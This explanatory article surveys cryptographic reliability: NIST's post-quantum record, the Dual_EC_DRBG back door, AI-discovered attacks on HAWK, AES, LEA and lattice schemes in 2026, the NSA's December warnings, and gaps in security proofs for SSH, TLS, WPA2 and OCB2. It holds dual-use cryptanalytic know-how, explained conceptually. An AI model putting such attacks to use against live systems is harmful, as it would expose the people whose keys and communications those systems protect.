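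The schemes NIST selected were later broken more often than the unbroken schemes it rejected, of which only 2 out of 20 were broken. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security, or that its choices attracted more attackers. He warns against reading too much into the difference, because the breaks were not independent. For example, one line of attack broke four similar schemes at once. None of the schemes that NIST finally chose as standards is among the 33 broken schemes.

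### A standard weakened on purpose

Bernstein also distinguishes how reliable a selection process is from how well it resists sabotage. The clearest case of sabotage is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardized in 2006. The company might have used a generator like this to produce its server's signing key.

The generator keeps a secret number and repeatedly multiplies two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, by it. It uses P to update the secret number and Q to produce the output. The standard specified both points without explaining where they came from. If whoever picked them knew a number d for which P = dQ, that person could reconstruct a multiple of Q from one output by guessing 16 missing bits, which is easy. Multiplying it by d gives the generator's next secret number and therefore every later output, even though the output looks random enough to everyone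 else.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, but they couldn't show that anyone knew d. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken the standard, and NIST withdrew it the following year. In 2015 the firewall maker Juniper discovered that somebody had tampered with its products. The intruders had replaced Juniper's Q with another point, presumably so that they could use the back door themselves. They could then have recovered a 256-bit key made with such a generator, even if the signature scheme that used the key was flawless.

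### What the record can predict

Apart from the deliberate case, symmetric primitives (ciphers with a shared key, and hash functions) have mostly weakened gradually, while structured public-key schemes have sometimes been broken suddenly. This is likely because a cipher's designer can keep adding rounds until no pattern seems to remain, but a public-key scheme needs a hidden pattern that lets the owner of the secret key do something that is hard for everyone else. An attacker who finds a way to use that pattern, as happened with the knapsack scheme, may not need to search at all.

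This tendency has exceptions, though. MD5 collapsed quickly, while RSA has declined slowly, as have the lattice schemes behind NIST's main new standards. Bernstein notes that attacks on lattices improved every year from 2018 to 2023. The designers of Kyber, which NIST chose for general encryption, estimated that breaking its smallest version takes between 2^135 and 2^165 basic operations. NIST's minimum was 2^143, so they could not rule out that this version was already slightly too weak.

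The record is also too short and too selective to give a reliable failure rate. People still use AES and SHA-2 partly because they have survived. Even ignoring this selection effect, the two have a combined record of only about fifty years without a practical break, which at 95% confidence is consistent with a risk of up to about 6% a year for each.

A more serious objection is that all those years were years of human work. Suppose AI systems did a century's worth of human cryptanalysis in one year. If the risk per year of human work is 6%, a break within that year is almost certain. If the risk is 0.01%, the chance is about 1%. Fifty years without a break isn't enough evidence to distinguish between these two rates.

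SIKE is the best evidence that scarce human attention mattered. Kani's theorem had been in print for 25 years and SIDH for 11 before anyone published the connection between them. Just before posting their paper, Castryck and Decru learned that two other researchers were pursuing related ideas. In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, a 2023 post on NIST's mailing list for post-quantum cryptography, the pseudonymous Doge Protocol asked whether AI could have broken SIKE much earlier. Bas Westerbaan, a cryptographer at Cloudflare, had already conceded in the same discussion that "We've been wrong in the past". But he added that there may be no much faster way to solve a problem, in which case even a future AI would make no difference.

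Some people go further and assume that every scheme has a break that a long enough search would find, which is the strong counterclaim applied to cryptography. Bernstein discusses a model of this kind and finds it hard to test. Every broken scheme would confirm it, and its supporters could say of any unbroken scheme that nobody had searched long enough.

When the mailing-list discussion resumed in 2025, Daniel Apon predicted that learning algorithms would make no real progress on Learning With Errors, the lattice problem behind Kyber. Sophie Schmieg of Google agreed, arguing that neural networks learn by small continuous adjustments and that the geometry of these problems doesn't indicate which adjustments lead toward a solution. This is a good reason to doubt that training a network on encrypted data will teach it to decrypt that data. It applies less to a system that reads the literature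 and looks for theorems like Kani's. In 2026, Claude found a symmetry that weakened HAWK, a signature candidate based on a different lattice problem.

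## Can AI find mathematical attacks that human cryptanalysts missed?

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found, a month after the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier said that AI was not advancing cryptography. One attack seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The other was several hundred times faster than the previous best attack on a shortened version of AES. Neither endangered any system in use, but by December the US government was warning of further discoveries that it would not describe.

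### The symmetry in HAWK

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK uses the simplest kind, a square grid, but hides which way it is turned. The secret key is a set of short steps at right angles that lead from each point to its neighbours. The public key describes the same grid using long, slanted steps. The long steps are enough to check a signature, but a forger needs the short steps, and recovering them gets exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows.

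A square grid has symmetries, called automorphisms, which map the grid onto itself without changing any distances. Flipping a two-dimensional grid over a diagonal is one example. An attacker who finds this flip can search only the points that it leaves in place, which all lie on one line, and a line is much easier to search than a plane. In HAWK, the symmetry roughly halves the number of dimensions that an attacker has to search at once.

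Earlier researchers had proved that a suitable symmetry would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one from HAWK's public key until Mythos did. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, this reduced the expected work from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the attack runs in a few hours. If it takes three hours, 2^64 operations would take the same computer about 23,000 years.

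The larger versions, which the designers meant for real use, still require too much computation to attack. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the original security, but HAWK would lose most of its efficiency, which was its main attraction. Its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme, which had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

Finding and checking the attack took Mythos about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees. Several copies of the model worked together, reading papers, running experiments and sending each other messages. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on keeping track of ideas and choosing software.

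Green was most concerned that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics. Mythos had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone else. The attack that broke SIKE similarly relied on an already published theorem, and AI makes that kind of thorough search much easier.

### Seven rounds of AES

The attack on AES is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker works forward from a message and backward from its encryption, guessing parts of the key on each side. It stores the possible results from one side in a huge table and looks up the results from the other. A match suggests that the guesses are right.

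At one stage of the previous best attack, the attacker had to try all 256 possibilities for an unknown value and look up each result. Mythos devised a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. It called this the Möbius Bridge. Similarly, if somebody adds the same unknown number to every entry in a list, comparing the differences between entries is quicker than trying every possible number, because the addition doesn't change those differences.

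The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, which would have cancelled some of the gain, but Mythos also found other savings. Overall, the attack became 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the running time. It still takes about 2^89 operations and 2^105 chosen messages, which is far more messages than anyone could collect, and the security margin is still three rounds.

Green considered this a small advance on work from 2013. He added that the speed-up is only theoretical, because nobody can run an attack this large to check whether it is faster.

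Mythos did not seriously attempt the problem at first. It wrote that it had found nothing on AES "because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher told it to look for new ideas, then sent only three substantive prompts over the next three days, mostly telling it not to settle for easy results or switch to another cipher. The search took about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then spent nearly a month verifying the result.

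Green thinks checking results is now the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that look right than results that are right. But this slows researchers more than it would slow an attacker. An attacker only needs attacks that can be run, and those are easy to check by seeing whether they recover the key.

The same post described a larger improvement in attacks on LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. It improved attacks on the hash function SHA-1 and the cipher Salsa20 by less than a factor of ten.

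Anthropic suggested that many ciphers have had too little scrutiny and may have weaknesses that models will soon find. The difference between LEA and AES fits this idea, but Anthropic was still studying the LEA attack, and it published its best results rather than a full list of successes and failures. A fairer test would give many models the same set of targets. Anthropic built such a test, CryptanalysisBench, with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin. It packages many ciphers so that anyone can measure how well a model attacks them. Anthropic gave no scores in the announcement, but noted that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

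### The lattice papers of November

In November, Claude found a possible weakness in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are finished standards, whereas HAWK was only a candidate. ML-KEM, the standard version of Kyber, lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is a signature scheme. NIST chose both to resist attacks by quantum computers.

Both rely on versions of Learning With Errors, in which the attacker sees many equations involving the same secret numbers. Ordinary algebra would solve them if they were exact, but each equation is off by a small random amount. With 256 secret numbers, an unstructured version needs a table of 256 × 256 = 65,536 coefficients. The standards save space by storing one row of 256 and making each new row by shifting the previous one along a place and flipping the sign of the number that wraps around.

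This regularity makes the schemes fast, but an attacker might also be able to exploit it. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that until November the most practical attacks essentially ignored it. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers with results from an unreleased version of Claude. The main one presented a quantum algorithm that exploits the regularity. For a row of length n and a fixed number of blocks, the algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps, or quasi-polynomial time.

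Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The O in the formula hides a constant, which can be any fixed number. The table uses illustrative constants and base-2 logarithms to show how much that constant matters.

| n | n^3 (polynomial) | n^(log n) | n^(10 log n) | 2^n (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^640 | 2^256 |
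| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1000 | 2^1024 |
| 65,536 | 2^48 | 2^256 | 2^2560 | 2^65536 |

With a constant of 10, the quasi-polynomial algorithm is far slower than the exponential one at n = 256, only just faster at n = 1,024, and vastly faster at n = 65,536. Such a result therefore describes what happens as n grows and may have no bearing on the sizes people use.

In the real algorithm, the exponent also grows with k, the number of structured blocks, so the work required rises steeply as k increases. The algorithm gains its advantage as n grows, but ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and raises k to get more security.

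The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of either standard. The new attack is therefore less practical than known attacks, which need far fewer operations and use ordinary computer operations, which are much easier to perform than quantum ones.

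CIRG expected somebody to improve the algorithm soon, and thought the key question was whether improvements would reduce the resources needed to break real systems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), similarly said that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources the extra blocks require. OpenAI's models were also making progress on similar problems. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) credits ChatGPT-5.6 Sol with finding its main result in July. The problem it solves is closely related to Learning With Errors, but the algorithm isn't an attack because it needs more quantum samples than any known method can produce from the encryption problem.

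The other three papers from Anthropic strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, which increased confidence in them. Claude also found no better quantum attack on unstructured systems, and no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG called this "meaningful evidence" for the security of unstructured systems against quantum computers.

A failed search is stronger evidence that a system is secure if the model searched hard. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. Even with that information, a failed search by a 2026 model would be weak evidence about what a much better model might find.

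According to Aaronson, before the papers came out, a cryptocurrency executive posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it without revealing it early. Somebody then used AI models to suggest titles until one produced the same hash. The hash function worked as designed, but it can only hide an input that nobody can guess.

### The December warnings

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. It referred to "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*. AI companies had disclosed these discoveries to the government. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA advised operators to isolate and monitor systems they could not fix immediately.

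The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies judged in a calmer joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others issued a statement supporting the advice to migrate. On 3 December, NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its quantum-resistant standards and promised to retire the older ones sooner, but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

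The two government statements are compatible. An attack that costs a fortune per key would be a serious problem for an intelligence agency without being a widespread threat. The same is true of an attack that becomes practical in five years, because adversaries can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later.

Many people first assumed that the NSA meant the lattice papers, but the investor Nic Carter pointed out in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) that the agency's advisory recommends a set of algorithms that includes lattice schemes. He thought a laboratory might instead have found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor numbers or compute discrete logarithms. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) discusses rumours of an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. P-256, one of these curves,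 is among the most widely used for signatures and key agreement, and the company's server might well use it.

*Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) collects the indirect evidence. The NSA tells operators to use algorithms from a 2015 list where quantum-resistant schemes are unavailable. The list includes RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits and the curve P-384, but not the smaller curve P-256. Wang also notes that Google Chrome is dropping P-256 certificates.

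The list is weak evidence that something changed recently, because P-256 had been missing from it for eleven years. Chrome's decision is better evidence, though a browser maker might act on a confidential warning without having seen a working attack.

Wang also suggested that the NSA had long known of a weakness. In 2015 the agency advised suppliers who hadn't yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so, and to wait for quantum-resistant schemes. It cited progress in quantum computing, which Wang found implausible as a reason because useful quantum computers were so far away. But an agency that needs secrets to last for decades has good reason to plan that far ahead. Wang's theory also relies on the premise, offered without evidence, that a language model can now produce any mathematics humans have ever discovered.

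Neither the government nor the companies have said which systems the undisclosed discoveries affect, who made the discoveries, how they work or what resources an attack would take. They also haven't said whether anyone has carried out an attack, or whether one would need a quantum computer. Nobody has publicly shown a practical break of P-256.

### The elliptic-curve preprint

Adding a point P on an elliptic curve to itself x times gives another point, Q. In a P-256 signature scheme, P and Q are public and x is the secret key. Finding x from P and Q is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

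The best established general method for computing discrete logarithms on an elliptic curve, Pollard's rho, takes roughly as many operations as the square root of the number of points on the curve. cryptography.consulting's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* puts this at 2^128 operations for P-256 and 2^192 for P-384. Discrete logarithms of ordinary numbers are much easier to compute, because an attacker can break the numbers into small prime factors and combine what it learns about each one. The survey *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (October 2026) states that nobody knows a general equivalent of this method for elliptic curves.

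In a preprint released later that month, a team in Bochum, including Akshima and Kiltz, claimed a different, faster method. It builds on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which reviewers are still checking. According to Root.cz, the expected running time for a curve over a b-bit prime is 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)), which is subexponential, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than b.

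The O again hides a constant, C, and Root.cz reports that the preprint doesn't estimate the work needed to attack P-256. For b = 256, log b is 8 and the fourth root of 8 is about 1.68, so the formula gives about 2^(152C) operations. If C is 1, the attack takes about 2^152 operations, which is slower than Pollard's rho. If C is one half, it takes about 2^76, which a rich government might manage. If C is 10, it takes about 2^1522. The formula allows all three values of C, so it doesn't show whether P-256 is in danger.

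The key size at which the new method would become faster than Pollard's rho is just as uncertain. Pollard's rho takes about 2^(b/2) operations, so the new method is faster when the fourth root of log b exceeds 2C. That requires keys longer than 65,536 bits if C is 1, and keys longer than 2^256 bits, which no computer could store, if C is 2.

The algorithm may have a large constant, because the 3-SAT algorithm it builds on only helps with extremely large puzzles. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), Kanno examined a related algorithm that Liu, Zhang and Ren of Zhejiang University published on 24 November. Their version makes no random choices but also depends on OpenAI's work. Kanno applied it to P-256 and found that one step alone, going through a large number of combinations, would take far more computation than all of Pollard's rho. Kanno therefore saw no reason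 to change the usual estimate of 2^128, but allowed that a different way of counting the combinations might be faster.

Root.cz suggests that these results might explain why the NSA still accepts the larger curves. This could be true if C were about one half, since P-384 would then take about 2^112 operations to break and remain safe, while P-256 would be at risk. But nobody has shown that C is that small, and many other attacks would also threaten the smaller curve first. The preprint's claim that elliptic curves are weaker in principle than people thought makes the rumours slightly more plausible but doesn't confirm them.

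### Could AI end public-key encryption?

Schneier's June remark was out of date within two months. By then, a model had improved the best known attacks on several schemes, and one of those attacks had eliminated a serious candidate for a standard. According to Root.cz, Schneier has since written of a "break" of P-256, a claim that goes further than any result published so far.

The opposite prediction is that AI will find fast attacks on every public-key scheme. Green didn't expect this, but he thought public-key schemes were much more exposed than ciphers. He doubted that more intelligence would help much in breaking ciphers. Public-key schemes, however, need mathematical problems with a hidden pattern, and people have found only a handful of these. Green thought too few researchers had studied even the older ones to be certain that no good attacks remain.

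He mentioned the possibility that we live in "Minicrypt", Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which ciphers and hash functions can be secure but public-key encryption can't. The bank and the trader could still use AES if they had met to exchange a key. But a browser and an online shop that had never been in contact couldn't agree on a secret key over a public network, so much of the internet would need a new way to deliver keys.

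Signatures would survive without public-key encryption, because a hash function is enough to make them. To sign a single yes or no, the company could choose two random numbers and publish only their hashes. It would later reveal the first number for yes or the second for no. Anyone could check the revealed number against its hash, but a forger would have to find an input that matches the other hash. SLH-DSA, which NIST standardized in 2024, builds on this idea to sign many whole files. The signing server could therefore be secure as long as its hash function held up.

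The published evidence is far from showing that we live in such a world. The lattice algorithm is useless at real key sizes, the elliptic-curve preprint gives no usable estimate, and the HAWK attack doesn't carry over to other lattice schemes. The undisclosed discoveries could change this assessment, and they may not stay secret for long. OpenAI and Anthropic apparently refuted the same hypothesis on the same day, so another laboratory could plausibly rediscover a secret attack within months. Someone could steal it even sooner.

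Defenders can prepare without knowing which scheme will fail. CIRG recommended hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It also recommended crypto-agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. A web browser can switch algorithms easily because it updates every few weeks, but the NSA warned that signature checks built into hardware may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime. If the company's customers own machines that can only check P-256 signatures, the company will depend on that curve until the customers replace those machines.

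## What does a cryptographic security proof leave out?

Cryptographers usually publish a new scheme with a security proof, which shows that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that is assumed to be hard. People have broken several systems that had such proofs, mostly without any new mathematics, so a superhuman attacker may not need to be a superhuman mathematician. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) quotes a claim from two decades earlier that these breaks have since cast doubt on. The cryptographer Victor Shoup had claimed that such a proof rules out even shortcuts nobody has imagined, leaving only "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem".

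### The guessing game

A proof needs an exact definition of what counts as a break, and it is easy to choose a bad one. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) gives two examples. If the definition only requires that attackers can't find the key, a "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged satisfies it. If the definition only requires that attackers can't recover the whole message, a cipher that encrypts only the second half satisfies it.

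Cryptographers avoid both problems by defining security as a game:

1. The defender picks a random secret key.
2. The attacker asks for the encryptions of any messages it likes.
3. The attacker submits two messages of the same length, such as SELL and HOLD.
4. The defender tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and returns the result.
5. The attacker can ask for more encryptions, and then guesses which message it received.

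A blind guess is right half the time. The attacker's advantage is its chance of winning minus one half, so an attacker who wins 75% of games has an advantage of 0.25. The scheme is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can get more than a tiny advantage.

A cipher that always encrypts SELL the same way fails this test, because the attacker can ask for the encryption of SELL in step 2 and compare. Secure encryption must therefore include some randomness. In a harder version of the game, the attacker can also ask the defender to decrypt anything except the message in question.

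### A proof for the signing server

For signatures, the attacker can ask for signatures on any files it likes, and it wins if it forges one on a new file. Suppose the company's server uses Full Domain Hash, one of the simplest signature schemes. The scheme relies on a function f, like the one in RSA, that anyone can compute but only the owner of the secret key can reverse. To sign a file, the server hashes it and applies f in reverse to the hash. A customer checks the signature by applying f to it and comparing the result with the file's hash.

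Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proved this scheme secure with a reduction, which is a proof that any attack on a scheme could be used to solve a problem believed to be hard. Suppose a mathematician wants to reverse f at some number y and has a program that forges signatures. She runs the program and pretends to be the server, making up a hash whenever the program needs one. For every file but one, she picks a random number x and gives f(x) as the hash, so that she can answer x if the program requests a signature. For the remaining file, which she chooses at random, she gives y as the hash. If the program forges a signature on that file, f maps the signature to y, so she has reversed f at y.

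But she has to guess which file the forger will choose. If the forger looks at a billion hashes, she is right about once in a billion runs. Jean-Sébastien Coron found a better proof for RSA, in which the number of runs depends on how many signatures the forger asks for rather than how many hashes it computes. If the server signs 2^40 files, or about a trillion, she needs roughly 2^40 runs. So if the company chose an f that takes 2^128 steps to reverse, the proof guarantees only that a forgery takes at least 2^128 / 2^40 = 2^88 steps.

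Cryptographers call this factor of 2^40 the tightness gap, and a proof with a large gap is loose. A loose proof doesn't mean that a faster attack exists, and nobody knows of one that exploits the gap in Full Domain Hash. But in 2019 two researchers presented an attack on MQDSS, a signature candidate in the second round of NIST's competition. It needs 2^95 operations against a version meant to provide 128 bits of security. The attack doesn't contradict the MQDSS proof, which describes only what happens as keys grow and doesn't specify how large they need to be.

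Some gaps are so large that the proof guarantees nothing at practical sizes. Theorems about lattice schemes connect the difficulty of random cases to that of the worst cases of related problems. Koblitz and Menezes cite a calculated gap of 2^504 in one such theorem for reasonable key sizes. Even if the worst cases took 2^500 steps, the random ones could be trivial without contradicting the theorem. Confidence in ML-KEM at its actual size therefore has to come from failed attempts to break it.

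### The random oracle model

In the reduction, the mathematician made up the hashes. She couldn't do this with a real hash function such as SHA-256, because the forger could compute the hashes itself and see that hers were wrong. The proof works only if the hash function is a black box that returns a random value for each new input and the same value whenever that input is repeated. Cryptographers call this imaginary box a random oracle.

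Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that a scheme can be secure in the random oracle model and insecure with every real hash function. In a simplified version of their idea, a server signs normally but reveals its key to anyone who submits a short program that predicts the hash function's outputs. No short program can predict a random oracle, so the server is secure in the model. If the server uses SHA-256, an attacker can get the key by submitting the published code of SHA-256.

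Nobody would build that server, and Koblitz and Menezes argue that more than two decades of research have produced only contrived failures like this one. They add that schemes designed to avoid random oracles are often more complicated, and some are easier to attack in other ways. Goldreich wanted to abolish the random oracle model because people had mistaken a useful sanity check for real security. He also warned that a weakness that looks contrived in one setting may be natural in another.

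At least one failure is less contrived. Suppose the bank authenticates a message by hashing the secret key followed by the message. This would be secure if the hash function were a random oracle. But SHA-256 processes its input in blocks, and its output is its entire internal state after the last block. An attacker who sees one hash can continue the calculation and get a valid hash for a longer message without knowing the key. In 2009 researchers used the same property of MD5 to forge requests to the photo site Flickr. SHA-3 doesn't have this property, and there are also safe ways to authenticate messages with SHA-256.

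Koblitz and Menezes are still mostly right, because careful designers can avoid this problem. They mention a clearer way to state what the proof means, suggested by Bernstein: any successful attack must exploit some feature of the hash function. A superhuman attacker might find such a feature, though nobody has yet broken full SHA-256.

### Proofs that covered part of the system

SSH is the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines. *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2002) proposed several small changes to its encryption and proved the changed versions secure. *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) described an attack on SSH that would also work against a straightforward implementation of one of those versions.

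An SSH packet begins with an encrypted field that gives its length. The server decrypts this field first to learn how much data to wait for, and can check for tampering only after the whole packet has arrived. An attacker who has recorded an encrypted block from somebody's session can send it again as the start of a new packet. The server reads the first 32 bits of the decrypted block as a length and waits for that much data. The attacker sends junk until the server reports an error, and the amount of junk reveals those 32 bits of the secret message.

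OpenSSH, the most common implementation, usually rejected the false length immediately, so the attack recovered 32 bits only about once in 260,000 attempts. Against the proven version, an attacker could be sure of recovering those 32 bits within 16,400 connections if the user sent the same secret, such as a password, each time.

The proof was correct, but it assumed that messages arrive whole and that the server has only one way of reporting an error. It also left out the length field. Three other versions with security proofs resisted the attack. *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) analysed one of these, which used counter mode, in a more detailed model that accounts for how SSH really decrypts.

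Older versions of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, padded each message to fill a whole number of blocks, but Hugo Krawczyk's 2001 security proof left out the padding. Two years later, researchers showed that the time a server took to reject a tampered message depended on whether the padding was valid. An attacker who can detect the difference can check guesses about the message one byte at a time. A 16-byte block then takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with 2^128 for guessing the whole block at once.

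In 2006, engineers working on the encryption protocol TLS made valid and invalid padding take nearly the same time to process. They assumed that the small remaining difference in timing couldn't be exploited. A 2011 security proof for TLS included the padding but assumed that attackers couldn't tell valid padding from invalid. In 2013, Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson published an attack that exploited the timing difference.

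TLS 1.3 dropped this kind of encryption in 2018, and researchers analysed the new version far more thoroughly, partly with automated tools. The following year Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found that an attacker could send a client's own messages back to it and mislead it about who it was talking to. The attack affected a mode in which the two computers already share a key, and two published analyses of that mode had missed it.

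In Bluetooth pairing, two devices exchange points on an elliptic curve, then each displays a six-digit number for the owner to compare. Yehuda Lindell's 2009 proof assumed that the number depended on both coordinates of each point, but in real devices it depended only on the first. Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed in 2018 that an attacker could therefore change the second coordinate of each point to zero in transit, and that both devices would then agree on the key 0 a quarter of the time.

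A 2005 proof showed that the opening exchange of messages in the Wi-Fi standard WPA2 gives both sides the same secret key. The proof didn't cover the moment when a device starts using the key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that replays one of those messages so that the device installs the same key again. This resets a counter that is supposed to make the encryption of every packet different. The device then encrypts two packets with the same stream of numbers, the mistake that exposed Soviet messages in the 1940s. Software updates fixed this by preventing devices from reinstalling a key that is already in use.

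The ROCA flaw, also from 2017, was in how keys were generated. An RSA public key is the product of two large primes, and proofs about RSA assume that the owner picks them at random. To save time, chips from the manufacturer Infineon picked primes of a special form, which left far fewer to choose from. Researchers led by a team at Masaryk University found that they could recognize this form from the public key. They estimated that factoring such a 2048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000. The chips had passed official security certification, and Estonia had issued roughly 750,000 identity cards that contained them.

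### OCB2 and errors in the proofs themselves

OCB2, a method for encrypting messages and detecting tampering, failed because its security proof was wrong. It was published in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker could ask for the encryption of one suitable message and use it to forge another. Other researchers soon extended the attack to reading secret messages.

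The security proof for the encryption scheme OCB2 relied on a theorem about a smaller component that can run in two modes. The theorem applies only if a scheme never uses both modes at the same position in a message. OCB2 broke this condition when it processed the last block, and nobody publicly reported the mistake for 14 years.

Koblitz and Menezes list ten important security proofs that turned out to contain errors, seven of which had appeared at the field's two most prestigious conferences. They blame the pressure to publish. Reviewers work to tight deadlines, and authors often put proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read. Machine-checking would probably have caught the mistake in the OCB2 proof, but it wouldn't have helped with SSH, because the SSH proof was correct.

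### The dispute over provable security

Menezes and Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, began criticizing security proofs in 2004. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics "is often of limited relevance here" and leads to misleading papers. They think proofs make designers more precise and rule out some kinds of attack, but they prefer the word "argument" because people who hear that something has a proof tend to stop questioning it.

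Goldreich replied that cryptography needs rigour more than any other discipline. Designers can't rely on their sense of how a system normally behaves, because an attacker will put it into abnormal states. He blamed the failures on bad definitions and thought better ones would fix them. The quarrel became bitter in 2007, when Koblitz took his criticism to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007), a post on the blog *in theory*, links to letters replying to him from Goldreich, Boaz Barak, Jonathan Katz and Krawczyk. Damgård, in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, was more conciliatory and asked both theorists and practitioners to think harder about what the theorems mean in practice.

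The two sides agree that a correct proof about the wrong model doesn't protect anyone. They disagree about how much better the next model will be. The history of SSH supports Goldreich, since researchers identified what the model was missing and analysed a version that resisted the attack. The 2013 attack on TLS came twelve years after the first TLS proof, which supports Koblitz and Menezes's view that it is hopeless to capture every side channel in a formal model. Some models assume, for example, that an attacker learns at most half the bits of the key, but no engineer can guarantee that limit for a real device.

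### Which omissions can defenders close?

Attackers can also use a security proof to learn which attacks not to waste time on, an observation Koblitz and Menezes credit to Brian Snow. A superhuman attacker could also compare every assumption in the proof with the real system's code. The attacks on SSH, TLS, Bluetooth, WPA2 and OCB2 came between two and fourteen years after the proofs, and most needed careful reading more than difficult mathematics. An attacker with an AI system could probably have found some of them much sooner, but so could a defender using the same system before release.

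The parts of a protocol's rules that a proof leaves out are the easiest omissions to fix permanently, because the rules are written down. A more detailed model can include every message field and error reply, and a correct proof then covers them however clever the attacker is. The KRACK attack doesn't work on a device that follows the corrected rule. Designers can also make up for a loose proof by using larger keys, although Koblitz and Menezes say that standards bodies generally don't require this.

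Timing is harder to deal with because it depends on the machine as well as the protocol's rules, and better measurement can make a previously harmless timing difference exploitable. Each new chip can reintroduce bad key generation. A proof can require random primes, but the buyer of a sealed chip can't easily check how it picks them.

A security proof can also leave out an attack that matters only when people find new uses for a system. The standard definition of a secure digital signature dates from 1984 and requires only that nobody can forge one. It doesn't rule out an attacker making a second key under which somebody else's signature is also valid. This hardly mattered while people used digital signatures like written ones, because nobody had a motive to claim someone else's signature. But in an online lottery where players sign their chosen numbers, a cheat could use such a key to claim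 the winner's prize. In 2015 a researcher found that a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues identity certificates to websites, was vulnerable to this attack. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any website, but Let's Encrypt fixed the protocol before using it.

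## Can a formally verified kernel be hacked?

The security proofs for the seL4 kernel are about the program that actually runs, whereas most security proofs in cryptography are about a scheme on paper. Nobody has publicly reported a bug in the code the seL4 proofs cover since the developers finished the main proof in 2009. But the proofs assume that some of the kernel's other code is correct. In July 2026 the developers fixed a bug in that code that had let a program crash even verified versions of the system.

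### From the specification to machine code

seL4 is small because it does only what requires full control of the hardware, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers, file systems and networking run as ordinary programs on top of it. The kernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that a mainstream system has thousands of faults.

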